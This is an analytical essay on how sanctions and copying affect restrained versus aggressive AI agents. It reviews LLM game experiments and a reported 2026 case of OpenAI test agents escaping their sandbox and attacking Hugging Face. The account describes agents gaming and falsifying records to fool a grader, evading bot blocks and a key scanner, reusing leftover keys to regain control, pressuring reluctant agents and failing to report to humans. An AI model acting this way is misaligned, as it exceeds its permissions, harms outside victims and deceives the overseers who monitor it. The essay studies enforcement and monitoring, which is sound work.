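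Even the name of a sanction can change the result. Teo kept the payoffs the same but described the sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment", a difference of 4.8. In the main test, which used "deduction", sanctions lowered contributions by less than half that amount, 2.2 tokens. At 7 billion parameters, agents facing a "fee" contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than agents without any sanction. Because harsher names had no consistent effect, Teo concludes that cooperation falls because of the sanction's economic cost, not its name. But if renaming the sanction can reverse the result, a small drop in contributions is weak evidence about sanctions in general.

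Teo's agents answered in text, and the software recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't find a number in the reply. The models therefore punished at least as much as the results show. Teo expects these errors to have little effect on the estimates of who got punished, which is reasonable if unreadable replies were equally common regardless of what the other players had contributed.

### Whether restrained agents survive copying

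Most of these experiments don't copy agents, so they don't test whether aggressive agents would displace restrained ones. The experiments that do copy agents mostly have no separate form of punishment, so agents can only retaliate within the game, as Maynard Smith and Price's retaliators did.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the weakest could die out. In each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a player that defected against a cooperator earned 5.

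Suppose an opponent cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If each round has a probability $\delta$ of being the last, always defecting against this opponent earns $4+1/\delta$ on average, while cooperating earns $3/\delta$. Retaliation therefore deters defection only when $\delta$ is below one half. Payne and Alloui-Cros used probabilities of 10, 25 and 75 percent, so retaliation could protect cooperators at the two lower probabilities but not at 75 percent.

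The language models nearly always survived. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini were more cooperative than Google's Gemini models, and this was disastrous for them in hostile conditions. The Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors, and in one tournament they displaced all but one of their rivals, including OpenAI's model. These are old models, and each tournament ran only once. The results still fit the theory, because cooperative agents did well where defectors faced enough retaliation and badly elsewhere.

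Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, applied the replicator equation directly to agents running Kimi-K2. The agents wrote programs to play for them and could read their opponents' earlier code. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The researchers measured how each type did against the others and calculated which would spread.

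The results depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The plain payoff maximisers took over this game from any starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because a rule such as "copy the opponent's last move" is easy to program, whereas a good response on a grid is hard to write. If so, retaliation may protect restrained agents least in complicated settings, where most real agents work.

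Huynh and colleagues studied copying without punishment in a game where six players, with 40 units each, contribute over ten rounds towards a target of 120. If they miss it, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a known probability. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed its fair share of 20. Qwen3-235B usually kept pace with that share until the last round and then contributed nothing, so its groups often narrowly missed the target.

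Whether contributing slightly less than the fair share was an advantage depended on the size of the population. Suppose five agents contribute 20 each and one contributes 18, so the group misses the target and faces a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. On average, the five keep 2 units each and the sixth keeps 2.2. If these six are the whole population, the sixth agent does best and gets copied, even though it caused the failure. The catastrophe doesn't prevent this because it affects all six equally. If the population instead has 30 agents randomly assigned to groups of six, and still only one contributes 18, most fair contributors are in groups that reach the target and keep 20. Fair contributors then average about 16.9 units, compared with 2.2 for the agent that contributed 18.

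Payoffs from the actual games showed the same pattern. With six agents and a 90 percent risk, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, and groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when chance alone chose the models. With 30 agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won at moderate and high risk. The winners changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models, so the ranking of individual models isn't robust. They also cite work by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), in which prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

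*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combined copying with punishment. Agents repeatedly chose how much to donate to others, and the most successful agents' strategies shaped the next generation. Adding costly punishment raised scores in societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but not in societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. In the farming simulation, which combined copying with refusals to trade, enforcement slowed the loss of restraint but did not stop it.

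## Enforcement against AI agents in practice

In the models and laboratory games, researchers set the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. In practice, both depend on what companies, victims and governments manage to do. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorisation.

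An outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. It drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

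### The attack on Hugging Face

Each agent in the test had to break into a practice program by exploiting a specific weakness. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do. Many agents got stuck and looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other notes in a service that was only supposed to supply software, and about 1,200 agents used it this way between 8 and 13 July. On 11 July one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Others reproduced it, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automatic grader worked.

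The resource at stake for the agents was a passing grade. Hugging Face's losses didn't affect any agent's grade, just as the harm to outsiders, $h$, doesn't affect the hawk share in the unpoliced game.

Impossible tasks increased the temptation to cheat. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If a pass is worth $V$, cheats are caught with probability $p$, and those caught only lose the pass, cheating earns $(1-p)V$ on average, while honest work on an impossible task earns nothing. Disqualification therefore doesn't deter cheating on these tasks unless detection is certain. Removing them would help more, but OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended when training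 involves so many.

### Whether the agents policed each other

Of 533 agents on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Chassang also quotes an agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

No agent told a human, and when Wijk and colleagues searched all the records, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that found an exposed security key called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

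In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent sought the board's consent to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. The objector's name, 38148C, matches that of the agent that had found the first way to extract Hugging Face's data, apart from a capital letter. If they were the same agent, it behaved like a "sincere" punisher, objecting to one offence while committing another.

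Agents also used vetoes and requests to hold off, but mostly to stop their shared projects from interfering with each other. They pressured reluctant members too. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, then tried to delay. Another told it to honour the commitment because the result would "save hundreds", and the reluctant agent seems to have given in. Boyd and Richerson's warning that enforcement can stabilise almost any norm applies here, even though the pressure was only verbal.

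Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, and many agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. Relatedness may explain this, since about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a single research model. The rest ran on OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Training may also explain it, because OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool and thinks the habit carried over. The agents were generous to each other and aggressive to outsiders, like the cooperator groups in Sobkowicz's simulations.

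A very small tendency to report might have been enough to alert a human. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been 70 percent. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, so adding more copies may raise that chance only a little. Chassang compares the problem with counterinsurgency, where civilians are more willing to inform on insurgents if the authorities protect them and provide useful services. Agents would at least need somewhere to send a report, and they would need to be trained to treat reporting as part of the job.

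### A penalty that existed only in the agents' minds

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They held off on submitting these answers because they believed the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, but OpenAI was not running any such check.

The imagined penalty changed what the agents did, but it didn't make them restrained. They worked hard on ways to fake or erase the record. At least 96 of the records, about 7 percent, contain falsified entries, though all those that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader and rarely considered human reviewers. Lo and Zhao's model predicts this kind of display when the expected penalty is large and agents lose less by pretending than by showing restraint, and on an impossible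 task a restrained agent loses the whole grade.

The supposed penalty also encouraged further offences. Agents that had already seen a forbidden answer believed they were bound to fail, so they had little to lose by volunteering for risky experiments. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one of them reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." A sanction that takes everything after the first offence can't deter another, and lifetime bans have the same drawback.

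### How methods and aims spread

Chassang argues that ideas and goals multiplied among the agents, although the agents didn't copy themselves. For instance, an agent running low on computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. While active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

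The agents copied behavior fastest when they could see that it had succeeded. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. This resembles the imitation of successful strategies in the replicator equation, but it took hours instead of months, and the agents' weights did not change.

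Ease of copying seems to have mattered too. At least three agents apparently falsified their records before the agent whose method became popular, but that agent also posted ready-to-use code with instructions. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be why its method spread, but warn that the times they reconstructed could be wrong. If ease of copying did matter, enforcers who can't remove every trace of a method should start with the versions that are easiest to reuse.

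The habits also came from training. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one run, attempts to probe systems outside the task had also increased. Rewards like these make the transmission term in the Price equation positive.

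### How long detection took

OpenAI had several chances to act before it stopped the tests:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | similar conduct continued in June |
| 27 June | an alert led staff to the same security test | on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
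| 5 July | an outage led staff to signs that agents had taken control of the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found the intruder | Hugging Face cut off access |
| 19 July | an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the attack on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI noticed something on four of the dates in the table but stopped the model on only one. One in four is not a reliable estimate of $p$, the chance of detection and punishment, because four occasions are too few and the table leaves out whatever nobody noticed.

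Hugging Face blocked the attackers about two days after they got in, but didn't know whose they were. On 16 July, it publicly blamed an unidentified autonomous agent. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it found that its agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The victim detected the attack sooner, but only the developer had the records that identified the lineage.

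The delays were longer when OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September, so at least two months passed before the government could impose any penalty.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which covers models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This should raise $p$, but it will also interrupt more harmless work, a trade-off that the enforcer in Ely and Szentes's economy also had to be willing to accept.

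Thorough inspection remains expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about \$400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly \$300 for each agent's record. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no specific case of it lying to them, but couldn't rule it out.

### Which lineage paid

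The research model received the heaviest penalty. OpenAI locked its weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. While the ban lasts, the lineage's fitness is zero. But OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage and decides case by case which models can return to use, so the penalty could be only a delay. The penalty also affected few copies, because OpenAI never meant to release the model and only a few employees used it.

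GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products made a model over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. If that result holds, withdrawing Sol would mainly have removed restrained agents. But the restraint comes from those instructions and software rather than the weights, so the same weights may be less restrained when someone runs them without those protections.

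OpenAI's first clean-up removed the shared files but did not change the model's weights. The rebuild on 6 July erased the old message board, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. Their model had been in training while the earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software service. The later agents ran on a different internal model, so locking the first model's weights would not have prevented this. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

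The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to determine whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. Without that information, a developer might retire one model and train the next on the same faulty tasks. OpenAI now plans to use rewards that discourage misconduct during training and to set thresholds for stopping a run.

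The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That prevents customers from running copies, but a company can keep training a shelved model or train a new one on its outputs (distillation). OpenAI says that its tests for misconduct will in future cover models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation. If the next product inherits the shelved model's behavior, such tests would matter more than the cancelled release.

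The main penalty of a temporary pause is lost time. During a three-month pause, rivals that grow by 5 percent a month get about 16 percent ahead. If the model then returns with the same weights, it is as disposed to cause damage as before. A company that pauses all its models holds back its restrained agents as much as its aggressive ones, and its competitors gain whether or not their agents behave better.

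### Blocking agents at the door

Hugging Face's automatic defences blocked some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, and the agents then looked for connections that would look like home users'. Its scanner also rejected an upload that contained a secret key, and the agent considered how to disguise the key. These are the kind of weak safeguards Chassang warns about, because the agents could keep trying.

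Cutting off access worked better because the remaining agents could no longer get in. But it wasn't the only thing that ended the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had already stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why.

The block also had little deterrent effect, at least in the quoted examples. One agent took the loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait it out. Another told the board that the route no longer worked. An exclusion that looks like an outage can stop an agent from doing damage without giving it any reason to behave differently elsewhere.

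Exclusion also partly affected the wrong accounts. The agents had got in with real users' credentials, so blocking an account could shut out its owner while the agents switched to another account. To exclude the lineage, a platform would need to recognise the model behind an account, and Hugging Face didn't learn which company's models were involved until 20 July.

### Legal pressure and the reward for silence

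Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 4 August, the State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, and asked it to preserve its records. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, called OpenAI's answers to his questions insufficient and complained that it had not released the agents' logs.

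An inquiry can make a penalty more likely but doesn't impose one, and the eventual penalty is limited in size. The EU's AI Act, for example, caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If regulators punished one violation in four, the expected fine for a large company would be at most 0.75 percent of turnover. A company that gained more than that from each violation would still profit, unless lost customers or court judgments added to its losses.

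Outsiders can't punish incidents they don't know about. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

Heavier penalties could make such silence more attractive. Suppose a developer loses $D$ if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, outsiders find out with probability $r$, and it then loses $F$. Reporting is better for the developer only if $D<rF$. If outsiders discover one in four hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one must be more than four times the penalty for a reported one. Wijk and colleagues had a related worry, that their findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. They say this influenced some decisions about how to write and edit the report, though they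 stand by its conclusions.

### One incident and long-run selection

The July records cover which agents joined an attack but not which models OpenAI or its customers later copied because of it, so they can't show whether selection occurred. Nearly all of the 1,200 agents ran on one of two models, so they are closer to two independent observations than to 1,200.

The sample is also unusual. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues studied those that used the message board. Some of the others may have had the same opportunities and not taken them. The agents on the board also ran with safeguards missing, were given many impossible tasks and, in some cases, had enough computing budget to run for days. Ordinary coding agents rarely work under all these conditions, so the 90 percent participation rate on the board is weak evidence of how common aggression is among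 agents in general.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving several generations of models the same unannounced tests and recording how often each model caused damage, how its developer responded, and how many copies people ran afterwards. If damage fell even in unmonitored work, and the less damaging models gained users, that would suggest enforcement was selecting among agents as well as deterring them.
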